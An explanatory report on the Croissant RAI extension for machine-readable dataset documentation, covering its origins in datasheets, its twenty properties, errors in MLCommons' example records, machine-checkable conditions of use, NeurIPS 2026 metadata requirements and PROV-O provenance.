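# The Croissant RAI extension: machine-readable responsible-AI documentation for datasets

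## Datasheets, Croissant and the origin of the RAI extension

The Croissant RAI (responsible AI) extension is a vocabulary for documenting machine-learning datasets in a form that software can read. It has twenty properties, which are named entries such as `rai:dataBiases`, where a dataset's creators record how they collected and labelled the data, what biases and gaps they know of, and what they think the data is good for. The industry consortium MLCommons published version 1.0 of the extension on 6 March 2024, together with version 1.0 of Croissant, the dataset metadata format it extends. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has since made RAI metadata compulsory for dataset submissions to its Evaluations and Datasets track.

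People who train models often use data that somebody else gathered, and the files alone rarely show who chose the labels or why some records are missing. The extension addresses this problem. Its own paper, *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (Jain, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024), cites a 2018 study of a model for detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, and attributes such models' failures at other hospitals to problems in how the training data was collected. A developer who receives only the images and the diagnoses has little chance of spotting these problems before the model is used on new patients. With a note on which hospitals supplied the scans, and how, the developer would know what to test, though the data would still have the same problems.

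### Datasheets for datasets

The best-known remedy, the datasheet, predates Croissant and needs no software. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, borrowed the idea from electronics, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. They proposed that every dataset come with a document in which its creators answer set questions. The questions fall into seven groups that roughly follow the life of a dataset: motivation, composition, collection process, preprocessing (including cleaning and labelling), uses, distribution and maintenance. The composition questions cover whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, by age or gender for instance, and how large each one is. The collection questions cover who gathered the data and what they were paid. The questions on uses include "Are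 there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?"

Gebru and colleagues wanted datasheets to change how dataset creators work as well as inform users. They ask creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, so that a difficult question can still change the plan, and then to answer each group of questions when they reach the relevant stage. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they opposed automating the answers because creators who don't write them have no reason to stop and reflect.

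The datasheet authors spent about a year refining their list of questions. They first tried it on two well-known datasets, one of faces and one of film reviews, and then gave it to product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these were in a separate section, so the authors moved them into the other sections. The same avoidance could occur with any format that has a separate field for biases.

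"Datasheets for Datasets" acknowledges the limits of datasheets, which do not prove what a dataset contains. Dataset creators cannot foresee every use, and they may lack the demographic information that would expose a bias. Writing a datasheet takes time and may create legal risk for the organisation that publishes it. The paper also predicts that teams will write datasheets only where the work fits into their existing tools and routines, which is roughly the gap Croissant's designers later tried to fill.

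Researchers had cited the proposal more than 2,000 times by 2025, according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), though citations are a better measure of how well known it is than of how much it is used. Datasheets remain standard advice, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that no training dataset enter a registry without one. Related formats include data statements, which cover language data and the demographics of its speakers, and data nutrition labels, which give figures such as the distribution of each variable, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). Data cards, another related format, are structured summaries for people working on a machine-learning project.

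Jain and colleagues criticize this family of documents for being written mostly in prose, overlapping in format, lacking a standard structure, and not being connected to the repositories and programming tools through which people get their data. With datasheets alone, a researcher who wants every image dataset whose labels came from paid crowdworkers has to find each document and read it.

The complaint describes datasheets accurately, but it partly faults them for lacking something Gebru and colleagues never meant them to supply. They wrote that datasheets should not replace schemas for classifying datasets or serve to track provenance. The RAI extension does not fix all four faults. It gives the answers common labels and a place in a file that tools already read, but most of the answers are still prose.

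### Core Croissant

The format underneath the extension, which this report calls Core Croissant, was created to address a more practical problem. In *Croissant*, Google's launch announcement, Benjelloun and Mattson (2024) complained that every dataset has its own ad hoc arrangement of files, so anyone who wants to reuse one must first work out how it fits together. With Croissant, the publisher leaves the existing files as they are and adds one that describes the others.

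A Croissant file is written in JSON-LD. JSON is a plain text format made of keys and values, such as the key "license" followed by the name of a licence. "LD" stands for linked data, which means that each key corresponds to a web address that fixes its meaning, so "license" means the same thing in files from different publishers. Many of the keys come from schema.org, a vocabulary for describing web content that search engines can read. A search engine that supports schema.org can therefore find a Croissant dataset on any website that embeds the description in the dataset's page. More than 40 million datasets on the web already used schema.org when Croissant appeared.

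*Croissant*, the research paper on the format (Akhtar, Benjelloun and colleagues, 2024), divides a dataset description into four layers. The fragment below, shortened from the paper's example, includes part of each layer. It describes PASS, a large collection of images without people.

```
"@type": "sc:Dataset",
"name": "PASS", "license": "cc-by-4.0",
"distribution": [{"@type": "cr:FileSet", "@id": "image-files", "includes": "*.jpg"}],
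"recordSet": [{"@type": "cr:RecordSet", "@id": "images", "field": [
  {"@type": "cr:Field", "@id": "images/coordinates", "dataType": "sc:GeoCoordinates"}]}]
```

The first two lines belong to the dataset metadata layer, which covers what the dataset is, its name and its licence. The third belongs to the resources layer, which lists the files, here every image ending in ".jpg". The structure layer begins with "recordSet" and arranges the contents of those files into records, one per image, with fields that are like the columns of a table. The last entry, "sc:GeoCoordinates", belongs to the semantic layer and lets software recognise the numbers in this field as a place on Earth. The semantic layer also marks information specific to machine learning, such as which records are for training and which are for testing. The prefixes show where a term comes from: "sc" for schema.org, "cr" for Croissant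 and, in files that use the extension, "rai".

With this metadata, a program can find a dataset, download it and feed it to a model, but it cannot determine whether the images over-represent some countries. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026), which sets out the current version, 1.1, requires entries such as the name, description, licence, creator, publication date and files. None of the required entries describes how the creators labelled the data or what is wrong with it. Version 1.1 added machine-readable provenance and terms of use to the core format (MLCommons, 2026), but documentation of bias, labelling and limits still belongs to the extension.

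Attaching that documentation to Croissant was attractive because the tools already existed. In an MLCommons interview about a year after the launch, Omar Benjelloun, the Google engineer who co-chairs the Croissant working group, said the group had defined the format with three dataset repositories (Kaggle, Hugging Face and OpenML) and the teams that build software for loading data. He contrasted this with the usual method, in which experts write what they think is the perfect standard and then try to persuade others to adopt it. In 2026 the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that helped to write version 1.1, counted over 800,000 datasets with Croissant metadata on Hugging Face alone. However, the repositories generate much of this metadata automatically, so the total doesn't show how many datasets have RAI properties.

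### How the working group made the extension

Benjelloun and Mattson wrote that responsible AI had been a key goal of Croissant from the start. The working group's other co-chair, Elena Simperl, is a professor at King's College London and director of research at the Open Data Institute. Nitisha Jain, also of King's, was the first author of the paper on the extension. The paper lists six other core contributors: Simperl, Benjelloun, Mubashara Akhtar of King's, Joan Giner-Miguelez of the Universitat Oberta de Catalunya, Rajat Shinde of a NASA data-science team, and Lora Aroyo of Google. Giner-Miguelez had written a doctoral thesis on dataset documentation and said one reason for the work was that companies tend to neglect this side of data, according to UOC (2024), the Catalan university's news service.

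The group followed a procedure called vocabulary engineering, which MLCommons' *Croissant RAI Specification* (2024) sets out in six steps:

1. Define the use cases, meaning the situations in which somebody would need the documentation.
2. Compare existing documentation vocabularies, to find where they overlap with Core Croissant and where they leave gaps.
3. Fix the scope by writing competency questions, which are questions that the finished vocabulary must be able to answer. "How many people labelled each item?" would be one of the kind.
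4. Design the new concepts on top of Croissant.
5. Implement that design.
6. Test the result by annotating example datasets for each use case.

Jain and colleagues merge the fourth and fifth steps into one and describe brainstorming sessions and two-week work cycles with participants from several fields. Insiders did at least part of the testing in the last step. One of the published examples, a set of chatbot conversations with safety ratings called DICES, is Aroyo's dataset, and members of the NASA team contributed the material on satellite data. These examples show that people who know a dataset well can describe it with the properties, but they are weak evidence of whether a creator new to the vocabulary could do the same.

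For the second step, the group examined eight sources:

| Source | What it is |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face dataset cards | Prose reports that the repository encourages creators to publish, similar in structure to datasheets |
| Kaggle metadata | Details of content and context that users upload with a dataset |
| Data nutrition labels | A standard label for examining a dataset |
| Data cards | Structured summaries for use throughout a project |
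| Croissant | The base format itself |
| CrowdWorkSheets | A framework for recording the main decisions in labelling by crowdworkers |
| Fairness Datasets Ontology | A formal map of the terms in short "data briefs" about fairness datasets |
| DescribeML | A small computer language for a dataset's structure, provenance and social concerns |

Datasheets for datasets are not on the list, but they influenced the extension both indirectly and directly. Jain and colleagues trace the Hugging Face cards and the nutrition labels back to datasheets, and the extension's first use case repeats the datasheets' seven groups of questions as the stages of a dataset's life. MLCommons credits Hugging Face's documentation as the inspiration for the properties on social impact, biases and limitations, and Kaggle's as the origin of the property on data collection.

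The specification lists seven use cases. The data life cycle covers a dataset's history from its purpose to its maintenance. Data labelling covers who or what produced the labels, and with which tools. Participatory data covers data made by a loosely coordinated crowd, such as Wikidata, which has roughly 23,000 editors. AI safety and fairness evaluation covers known biases, sensitive information and uses to avoid. Regulatory compliance helps legal teams check, for example, whether they can meet the European AI Act's requirement to document training data. Traceability, as the specification describes it, is largely about explaining a model's predictions. Inclusion concerns whether groups such as disabled people appear in the data and among those who made it.

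MLCommons stated that traceability and inclusion were not the focus of the first release, and Jain and colleagues list only the other five. In the launch announcement, Benjelloun and Mattson named explainability among the needs that the new vocabulary covered, but the specification published the same day left it for later.

Even the five use cases are not equally well covered. The specification lists a use case beside each property, but participatory data is never the one listed. It relies instead on properties listed under the other use cases, mainly labelling. Jain and colleagues call it crucial to record the demographics of the people who collect participatory data, yet the only property in version 1.0 for contributors' demographics is about annotators, the people who add the labels. A citizen-science project that wanted to describe its volunteers would have to do so in the general description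 of its data collection.

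## The twenty properties and what a record looks like

The table arranges all twenty properties by the datasheet's seven groups of questions. MLCommons sorts them by use case instead, so a few of the placements are a matter of judgement. All the names in the second column carry the prefix `rai:`. Version 1.0 seems to have had no successor by December 2026. MIT's *RAI Metadata*, the guide to a tool that generates Croissant files, still followed version 1.0 in late November.

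| Datasheet group | Properties in the RAI extension | Core Croissant or schema.org | No property of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | None | `creator`, `funder`, `description` | Why the creators made the dataset |
| Composition | `dataCollectionMissingData`, `personalSensitiveInformation`, `dataBiases` | Files, record sets, fields, training and test splits | Size of each subpopulation; offensive content; synthetic data |
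| Collection | `dataCollection`, `dataCollectionType`, `dataCollectionRawData`, `dataCollectionTimeframe` | Provenance, since version 1.1 | Collectors' pay; ethical review; whether people consented |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | `dataPreprocessingProtocol`, `dataImputationProtocol`, `dataManipulationProtocol`, `dataAnnotationProtocol`, `dataAnnotationPlatform`, `dataAnnotationAnalysis`, `annotationsPerItem`, `annotatorDemographics`, `machineAnnotationTools` | Which field holds the labels | Whether the creators kept the raw data |
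| Uses | `dataUseCases`, `dataLimitations`, `dataSocialImpact` | Conditions of use, since version 1.1 | Earlier uses of the dataset |
| Distribution | None | `license`, `publisher`, `datePublished`, `url` | Export controls |
| Maintenance | `dataReleaseMaintenancePlan` | `version`, `dateModified`, `isLiveDataset` | How outsiders can contribute |

The extension adds no properties for motivation or distribution. Omitting distribution is sensible because schema.org already had properties for the licence and the publisher, and a second set could contradict them. The lack of a property for the dataset's purpose is a gap, since creators have to put it in the general description or under `rai:dataUseCases`, which is about what other people should do with the data.

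On composition, the guidance for `rai:personalSensitiveInformation` lists attributes to consider, including gender, age, language and socio-economic status. The guidance for `rai:dataBiases` is only to describe biases "if applicable". A creator could give the size of each subpopulation there, but nothing prompts them to. In its text on the inclusion use case, MLCommons mentions a `dataCollectionDemographics` property for the demographics of the people a dataset describes, but the table of properties doesn't define it.

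The four collection properties cover the process in general, the method, the source of the raw data and the dates.

Nine of the twenty properties concern processing and labelling, and six of those are about labels alone. `rai:dataAnnotationProtocol` describes the annotators' task and the kind of workforce, and `rai:dataAnnotationPlatform` names the tool they used. `rai:dataAnnotationAnalysis` describes how individual judgements became final labels, including any systematic disagreement between demographic groups. The other three give the number of human labels per item, the annotators' demographics and any software that did the labelling. The extension goes further here than a datasheet, which has no question about how many people judged each item.

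The three processing properties are harder to tell apart. Imputation means filling in missing values, and preprocessing means making the data usable by a model, for example by dropping incomplete entries. MLCommons defines manipulation only as the "data manipulation process". In its own examples, the record for ROOTS, a text corpus, lists deduplication under manipulation, while the record for The Stack, a source code corpus, lists it under preprocessing. A search for deduplicated datasets that checked only one property would miss one of these two datasets.

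Under uses, `rai:dataLimitations` covers known weaknesses and uses that the creators advise against, so it most closely matches the datasheet question about tasks to avoid. `rai:dataSocialImpact` covers wider effects. The single maintenance property covers the update schedule, the maintainers and the policy for retiring old versions.

### Types and cardinality

Each property has an expected type (the kind of value it takes) and a cardinality (how many values it may have). Eight of the twenty properties allow only one value, and the other twelve allow several. For example, a creator can list each bias separately under `rai:dataBiases`, but `rai:dataSocialImpact` takes a single text.

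Nineteen of the twenty properties take text, and the other, `rai:dataCollectionTimeframe`, takes dates. A program can compare dates, so it could list every dataset whose creators stopped collecting data before 2020. It can do little with free text beyond retrieving it and searching it for words.

This applies even to `rai:annotationsPerItem`, which is supposed to hold a number. MLCommons could have required Croissant's integer type here. Text lets a creator explain a count that varies from item to item, but software can't rely on finding a number.

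`rai:dataCollectionType` comes closest to having a fixed list of values, with sixteen recommended ones such as "Surveys", "Web Scraping" and "Others". MIT's tool translates several common terms into recommended values, but writes "Interviews", "Crowdsourcing" and "Simulations" unchanged because the list has no good equivalent. Of MLCommons' own four examples, only the record for The Stack keeps to the list. Two others put a sentence about the size of the dataset in this property. The ROOTS record has "Manual Human Curation" instead of "Manual Human Curator", so an exact search for the recommended value would miss it.

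### The DICES-350 record

DICES-350 suits the vocabulary well, because the dataset exists to show how different people judge the same material. It consists of 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The creators drew them from a corpus of about 8,000 and had a varied group of raters judge each one on 16 safety criteria. The MLCommons record for it fills in ten of the twenty properties. Three of them, shortened, look like this:

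```
"rai:dataAnnotationPlatform": "Crowdworker annotators with task specific UI",
"rai:annotationsPerItem": "350 conversations were rated along 16 safety criteria ... 104 unique ratings per conversation.",
"rai:annotatorDemographics": "... a pool of 104 raters ... 57 women and 47 men ..."
```

A human reader can learn from the full text that the creators recruited 123 raters and removed 19 for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 included 49 members of Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 people from Generation X or older. There were 25 white raters, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial. Someone testing a chatbot for pensioners would see that few, if any, of these raters were the right age.

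Software can use much less of this record. A program can find `rai:annotatorDemographics`, since the name is the same in every file that follows the specification, and it can display the contents or list the datasets that lack it. It cannot sort datasets by the number of raters per item, because in this record that number is in a sentence with two others. A program that took the first number would wrongly give 350 as the number of raters per conversation. It also cannot pick out the datasets in which at least half the raters were women, although the record contains the figures.

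A language model can extract the number 104 from the sentence, and MLCommons now expects AI agents to help judge datasets against responsible-AI criteria, so free text is a smaller obstacle than it was in 2024. But the model has to interpret each record separately, and it can't reliably recover details that the creators left vague.

The core format has a stricter alternative. In one example from the Croissant 1.1 specification, each label in a set of images links to the person who gave it, with columns for the annotator's gender and age. Age is stored as an integer, so software could calculate the annotators' average age. But the publisher has to release a row of personal details for each annotator, whereas DICES-350 needs only totals.

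### Errors in the published examples

The format does not check whether a value is true, or even whether it concerns the right dataset. The examples on MLCommons' own specification page, as of September 2025, show this most plainly.

ROOTS is a 1.6-terabyte collection of text in many languages, used to train the language model BLOOM. The value of `rai:dataBiases` in its record is a word-for-word copy of the DICES statement. The statement discusses safety ratings for conversations and the number of age groups among the raters, which have nothing to do with ROOTS. Presumably somebody used the DICES record as a template and forgot to replace this value. Jain and colleagues, who include the lead author of DICES, printed the start of the same passage in their paper on the extension.

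The record lists the actual biases of ROOTS under `rai:dataLimitations`. They include an excess of pornographic spam and of "privileged voices and language varieties". A user who read only `rai:dataBiases` would miss them.

Other entries for ROOTS are clearly copied from the dataset's paper. One limitation ends by referring readers to "the present section" for how the creators dealt with the problem, but a metadata file has no such section. According to the social impact entry, the source document lists no specific impacts, yet the dataset's creators show "a keen awareness" of them. The record also gives three values for `rai:dataManipulationProtocol`, which allows only one.

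The record for The Stack has a different fault, which is that some of its property names don't match the table. It uses `rai:dataCollectionRaw` instead of `rai:dataCollectionRawData`, and it splits the timeframe into `rai:dataCollectionTimeFrameStart` and `rai:dataCollectionTimeFrameEnd`. A program looking for the official timeframe property would find no dates, though the split is arguably the better design because it labels which date is which. The end date, 31 December 2022, is also doubtful, since according to the prose in the same record the downloads finished in June of that year.

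In its specification, MLCommons documents a set of satellite images of burn scars and puts the passage on how the creators cropped the images and filtered out cloud under `rai:dataCollection`. In their paper, Jain and colleagues put the same passage under `rai:dataProcessing`, which is not one of the twenty properties. The specification also has two spellings for one property, `rai:annotationPlatform` in the overview and `rai:dataAnnotationPlatform` in the full table. FAIR², a separate metadata project, has copied the spelling in the overview.

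Software could easily catch some of these mistakes, such as a wrong name or a surplus value, by comparing the file with the table. The validator that NeurIPS offers its authors checks that files are complete and correctly formatted. That kind of check would not catch the bias statement for ROOTS, which is text in a property that takes text. A human or model would have to know what ROOTS is to find the mistake. Four records are far too few to estimate an error rate, though they come from people who knew the vocabulary better than anyone.

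### Conditions of use that software can check

`rai:dataUseCases` records what the creators think the data is good for. For DICES-350, that is evaluating the safety of conversational AI while respecting diverse points of view. This guidance is useful, but a program can't turn it into a yes or no for a particular project. Prohibitions are also written in prose. The limitations in The Stack's record, for example, include a rule against selling personal information or using it for spam.

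Version 1.1 added a more formal option, conditions of use, to Core Croissant in January 2026. The RAI extension continues alongside these conditions as a machine-readable format for data cards and an "incubator" for community ideas, according to MLCommons' *Updated introduction of Responsible AI in the 1.1 spec*.

The simpler kind of condition is a code from the Data Use Ontology (DUO), a list of standard consent terms that biomedical researchers already attach to their datasets. A dataset that anyone may use for research of any kind carries this entry, shortened here from the example in the MLCommons specification:

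```
"usageInfo": [{
  "@type": "DefinedTerm",
  "name": "General Research Use",
  "termCode": "DUO_0000042"
}]
```

The code means the same thing in every file, so a search engine could filter on it without reading any prose.

For rules with several parts, MLCommons recommends the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL). W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* defines this web standard for stating what people may, must or must not do with content. An ODRL rule can permit one kind of use and attach constraints to it. The specification's example is meant to allow general research only if it is non-commercial.

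In that example, the explanation gives the code for general research, but the rule itself contains DUO_0000006, the narrower code for health, medical or biomedical use. A historian who wanted the data for non-commercial research would qualify under the explanation but not under the rule. Such an error matters more in a formal rule than in prose, because software would act on the code without anyone reading the explanation.

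Before release, one participant in the public review hosted by MLCommons (2025) argued against recommending the simple codes because they cover only part of DUO's terms and logic, while ODRL covers all of them. The contributor who wrote the change agreed that DUO would often need ODRL, but kept the example because it also shows how to attach terms from other simple vocabularies.

The Open Data Institute presented version 1.1 as a basis for "automated enforcement of consent and licensing". Chernov (2026), in *A Policy Profile for Croissant*, accepts that the format can now express conditions but argues that it lacks what a program needs to enforce them. Chernov finds five things missing:

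- There is no procedure for checking a condition against a request, so two programs can read the same rule and reach opposite verdicts without either breaking the standard.
- There is no limit on how much work a check may involve.
- There is no rule for a condition that a program doesn't understand. It might refuse the request, or skip the condition and carry on.
- There is no record of what the program checked and which values it saw, so an auditor can't reconstruct the decision later.
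- There is no account of how a dataset's conditions combine with the rules that govern the person or AI agent making the request.

The MLCommons example shows the first gap. Its non-commercial constraint has an operator, "equals", and the DUO code for non-commercial use, but nothing on the left-hand side to identify what should equal that code, so whoever writes the software has to decide. ODRL doesn't settle such questions either, since it leaves evaluation to implementers. Chernov points to two research groups that have each supplied a different method.

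The RAI extension is further from enforcement than either vocabulary. Chernov classes its properties as documentation for someone auditing a dataset and notes that none of them "takes a request and returns permit or refuse", which MLCommons never designed them to do.

Chernov's remedy is a small add-on with five operators, which test for a minimum, a maximum, membership in a list, equality, and the presence of a value. A dataset's rule might allow an analysis only if the quality score is at least 30. If the score is missing, or the rule uses any other operator, the program blocks the analysis and records why.

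Chernov tested the add-on on three dataset descriptions that had controlled a real run of a genomics pipeline, where it added about 12 microseconds to a decision that took 119. Chernov also generated 22 valid test policies and wrote each in three forms, one of them ODRL. All 552 resulting decision records matched across the forms. This gives limited support to the view that the missing piece is the decision procedure rather than another vocabulary, because the same program made all the decisions and the match shows only that the translation between forms is faithful. Chernov acknowledges that three real descriptions are very few.

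The generated tests showed how easily such rules go wrong. In an early version, a policy that gave "illumina" as plain text instead of the required list also allowed a request containing "illu".

On the fifth gap, Chernov compared the three datasets' conditions with four invented sets of rules for the people or agents making requests. Of 184 requests, 23 failed only the dataset's conditions and 12 failed only the requester's rules. These proportions mean little, because Chernov wrote the requesters' rules and weighted the requests towards violations. Whatever the proportions, a system that checks only one of the two will let through requests that the other would have stopped, because rules about a user don't cover whether the data has passed quality control, and a dataset's description doesn't cover whether the user's authorisation has lapsed.

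Chernov also found a defect that directly affects the RAI extension. A Croissant file lists the specifications it follows in an entry called `conformsTo`, including version 1.0 of the extension if the file has RAI metadata. Because of an omission in Croissant's definitions, software that reads the file as linked data receives each specification's address as plain text instead of a link. Chernov reported the problem to MLCommons and had received no response by 16 September 2026.

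## What NeurIPS requires, and how provenance is recorded

MLCommons can't make anyone use the vocabulary it publishes. NeurIPS has more leverage because researchers want their datasets in its proceedings. Its track for dataset papers began in 2021 and received 1,995 submissions in 2025, according to NeurIPS.

### From encouragement to requirement

In 2024 the organisers encouraged authors to submit a Croissant file and recommended datasheets and similar documents. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that the tools were immature and that many authors found the process burdensome. By 2025 Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Dataverse generated the file automatically, so the organisers made it compulsory. The organisers' main complaint was that reviewers had no reliable, common way to judge a dataset. With a machine-readable file, software could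 do some of the checking before a reviewer looked at the data.

The 2025 NeurIPS rule covered only Core Croissant and required no RAI properties, even though Lora Aroyo, one of that year's chairs, is a core contributor to the RAI extension. In its *Instruction Guide* (2025), NeurIPS asked authors for the dataset's web address, the Croissant file and confirmation that they had validated it. NeurIPS warned that an invalid file could lead to desk rejection (rejection without a full review).

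NeurIPS surveyed authors and reviewers after announcing its decisions, and 851 authors and 155 reviewers replied. Hosting the data went smoothly for 82% of the authors, while 16% had trouble, often with datasets of a terabyte or more. Among the authors, 63% rated the hosting and metadata rules effective or very effective in improving quality standards, and 58% agreed that the new requirements made reviews fairer or more thorough. Among the reviewers, 69% found the automated metadata reports useful. These are opinions about the process, and the reviewers' answers are weak evidence because only about 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers replied.

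In the initial submissions, 11.9% of the Croissant files lacked licence information, 4.9% lacked a description and 3.5% lacked a URL. Few submissions had any RAI documentation, which may simply be because nobody had required it. The organisers concluded that authors needed clearer instructions, that platforms should support RAI metadata and that validation at submission should be more extensive.

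The NeurIPS 2026 chairs required RAI metadata, announcing the rule on the conference blog on 4 May 2026, two days before the deadline for papers and datasets. They argued that standard information about how a dataset was made, its limits and its intended use would help researchers avoid misuse, biased results and misleading conclusions. The chairs and the team behind the RAI extension had together chosen a minimal set of entries.

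The requirement was older than the blog post. In an earlier version of its hosting guidelines, written before submissions opened in April, NeurIPS (2026) already told authors to add RAI entries to the file their platform generated. But that version listed all twenty properties of the extension, to be filled in "where relevant", and lacked three of the eight entries in the final list. An author who prepared early could therefore have filled in many optional properties and still had an incomplete file.

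NeurIPS was inconsistent about the penalty for missing RAI metadata. In the blog post, the chairs warned that they would flag submissions without it during review. In the final hosting guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) told authors to answer the RAI entries at least in the Croissant file, and warned that failure to do so "may constitute grounds for rejection". In the reviewing guidelines (NeurIPS, 2026), the penalty depended on how serious the problem was. Reviewers could let authors fix small faults when they replied to their reviews, but had to report serious gaps to the area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews. Empty or placeholder text could lead to desk rejection.

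None of these documents makes missing RAI metadata grounds for automatic rejection. However, NeurIPS desk-rejected submissions that clearly failed to provide a valid Croissant file.

The rule applies to submissions that introduce new data, including synthetic data, according to the FAQ from NeurIPS (2026). A paper that only tests models on an existing public dataset needs no Croissant file. Authors who release a processed version of an existing dataset do need one, and must describe the processing in it.

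### The minimal RAI metadata

Five of the eight required entries are properties from version 1.0 of the extension, and two come from the provenance standard PROV-O. The eighth, `rai:hasSyntheticData`, has the extension's prefix but isn't one of its twenty properties.

| Entry | What NeurIPS asks for |
|---|---|
| `rai:dataLimitations` | Gaps, quality problems and restrictions, and uses the authors advise against |
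| `rai:dataBiases` | Known or suspected skews, which groups or situations they affect, and how they could change a model's behaviour |
| `rai:personalSensitiveInformation` | Any information on matters such as gender, age, health, language, politics or religion |
| `rai:dataUseCases` | What the data is meant to measure, evidence that it does so, and the uses for which the authors have or haven't established this |
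| `rai:dataSocialImpact` | Likely benefits and harms, including misuse, and what the authors have done about the harms |
| `rai:hasSyntheticData` | True or false |
| `prov:wasDerivedFrom` | The web addresses of any source datasets |
| `prov:wasGeneratedBy` | How the authors collected, processed and labelled the data, and which people or software did each part |

Authors can fill these in with an online form, NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, whose guidance is much more demanding than the one-line definitions in version 1.0. For biases, for example, the guidance is to describe the actual distribution, such as annotators who came mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada and mostly had higher education, rather than write that a dataset "may contain demographic bias". Authors also have to state when a dataset contains no sensitive information, so that readers know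 someone checked.

The guidance also covers some topics from datasheets that have no dedicated property in the extension. These include crowdworkers' pay and, for medical data, whether an ethics review took place and its outcome. This information goes into the text of broader entries.

The biggest change is to `rai:dataUseCases`, which in version 1.0 lists recommended uses such as training or testing. NeurIPS now asks for evidence of construct validity, meaning that the data measures what it is meant to measure. For instance, exam questions intended to test reasoning may instead test whether a model has memorised published answers. The suggested evidence includes results from several models, human scores on the same tasks, expert checks of the correct answers and independent audits. For synthetic data, authors should also report how closely it resembles real data and whether it works as well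 for training or evaluating models.

A bare statement of purpose, like the one in the DICES-350 record, satisfies the 2024 definition but falls well short of this. Because the property name hasn't changed, a program that collects `rai:dataUseCases` from many files will get a short list of uses from some and an argument about validity from others.

### PROV-O

The two entries with the prefix `prov:` connect a dataset to other things, while the rest describe it in a block of text. They come from *PROV-O* (Lebo, Sahoo and McGuinness, 2013), a vocabulary that the World Wide Web Consortium adopted as a standard in 2013. It describes provenance with three basic classes. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset or a chart. An activity takes place over a period of time and can use entities or produce new ones. An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that is responsible for an entity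 or activity.

PROV-O's main example is a bar chart in a newspaper. A man called Derek combines government crime figures with a list of regions, then draws the chart from the combined table. In PROV-O, the chart `wasDerivedFrom` the table and `wasGeneratedBy` the drawing activity, which `wasAssociatedWith` Derek, who `actedOnBehalfOf` the newspaper. The table has similar links, so a reader who doubts the chart can trace it back to the government's figures.

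MLCommons recommends PROV-O for recording provenance in version 1.1 of Core Croissant. A creator can attach provenance to a whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. One published example is ImageNet-C, a deliberately distorted version of the image collection ImageNet. Its record links to ImageNet as the source and names the activity that produced the new version. MLCommons intends such links to give auditors a chain of custody. It named the web archive Common Crawl as an early adopter of version 1.1.

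Version 1.0 of the RAI extension has separate free-text properties for collection, preprocessing and annotation. NeurIPS puts all three under `prov:wasGeneratedBy`, as a series of activities, each with its own agents. Each activity is still described in prose, but software can count the activities and identify which agents were programs.

### An invented example

Suppose a research group releases CouncilMail, an invented benchmark for sorting letters to local councils by topic. The group starts with an older public dataset of letters. A script removes duplicates and very short letters, a language model proposes a topic for each of the others, and two people check the proposals. The provenance part of the Croissant file could look like this:

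```
"name": "CouncilMail",
"rai:hasSyntheticData": true,
"prov:wasDerivedFrom": {"@id": "https://example.org/old-letters"},
"prov:wasGeneratedBy": [
  {"@type": "prov:Activity", "@id": "filter",
   "prov:label": "Preprocessing",
   "description": "Removed duplicates and letters under 20 words",
   "prov:wasAssociatedWith":
     {"@type": "prov:SoftwareAgent", "prov:label": "clean.py 1.2"}},
  {"@type": "prov:Activity", "@id": "prelabel",
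   "prov:label": "Annotation",
   "description": "Proposed one of 12 topics for each letter",
   "prov:wasInformedBy": {"@id": "filter"},
   "prov:wasAssociatedWith":
     {"@type": "prov:SoftwareAgent", "prov:label": "ExampleLM 3"}},
  {"@type": "prov:Activity", "@id": "check",
   "prov:label": "Annotation review",
   "description": "Checked every topic and changed 8% of them",
   "prov:wasInformedBy": {"@id": "prelabel"},
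   "prov:wasAssociatedWith":
     {"@type": "prov:Agent", "prov:label": "Two paid annotators"}}]
```

The `prov:wasDerivedFrom` entry gives the address of the older dataset. If some letter writers later asked the older dataset's publisher to remove their letters, a program could find CouncilMail and every other dataset that gives the same address. It would miss a dataset that links to a copy on another website. The link also matters for licences, because a ban on commercial use of the older letters could carry over to the benchmark.

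The `prov:wasInformedBy` entries, which NeurIPS doesn't list among its requirements, record that each activity used the results of an earlier one. Software can use them to work out that the annotators saw the model's suggestions before deciding. This matters because people may accept a plausible suggestion that they would not have made themselves. Under version 1.0, the group would name the model in `rai:machineAnnotationTools` and could explain the order only in the prose about annotation.

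The 8% is probably the most informative detail, although it is still in prose. A very low figure might mean the model was good or the annotators weren't paying attention.

The value of `rai:hasSyntheticData` is debatable. NeurIPS tells authors to answer yes if the dataset includes any synthetically generated content. People wrote all the letters, but a model drafted the labels, and it is unclear whether labels count as content. A user who saw only "true", without the recorded activities, might think a model had written the letters.

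The fragment is also less complete than the crime chart example, where the combined table is an entity with its own description. The fragment has no entry for the filtered letters, so a reader can't tell exactly what the script passed to the language model. The group could add that entry, and could also add the filtered file if it had kept a copy.

Describing the agents can also conflict with anonymous review. NeurIPS's guidance asks for the institutions, languages and locations of the people who did the work, but in 2026 the track hid authors' identities from reviewers by default. If the group's own members had checked the labels, a full answer could have revealed who they were.

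### From platform file to reviewer

More than 80% of the papers accepted in 2025 had their data on Hugging Face, Kaggle, Dataverse or OpenML. Authors who use one of these platforms download its automatically generated file, which contains only Core Croissant. They upload the file to the RAI editor, fill in the entries it shows as missing, and export a new version. The form has space for five source datasets and for five activities with four agents each. Authors with a longer history to report can edit the file by hand.

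Some researchers can't upload their data because hospital records and company data often come with agreements that forbid it. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) describes MIT's tool for generating Croissant files, which runs on the researcher's own computer, so the data doesn't have to be uploaded. The tool reads the files in a folder and works out the structure of the data, including the type of each column. Joaquin Vanschoren, one of the 2026 track chairs, is a co-author of the paper.

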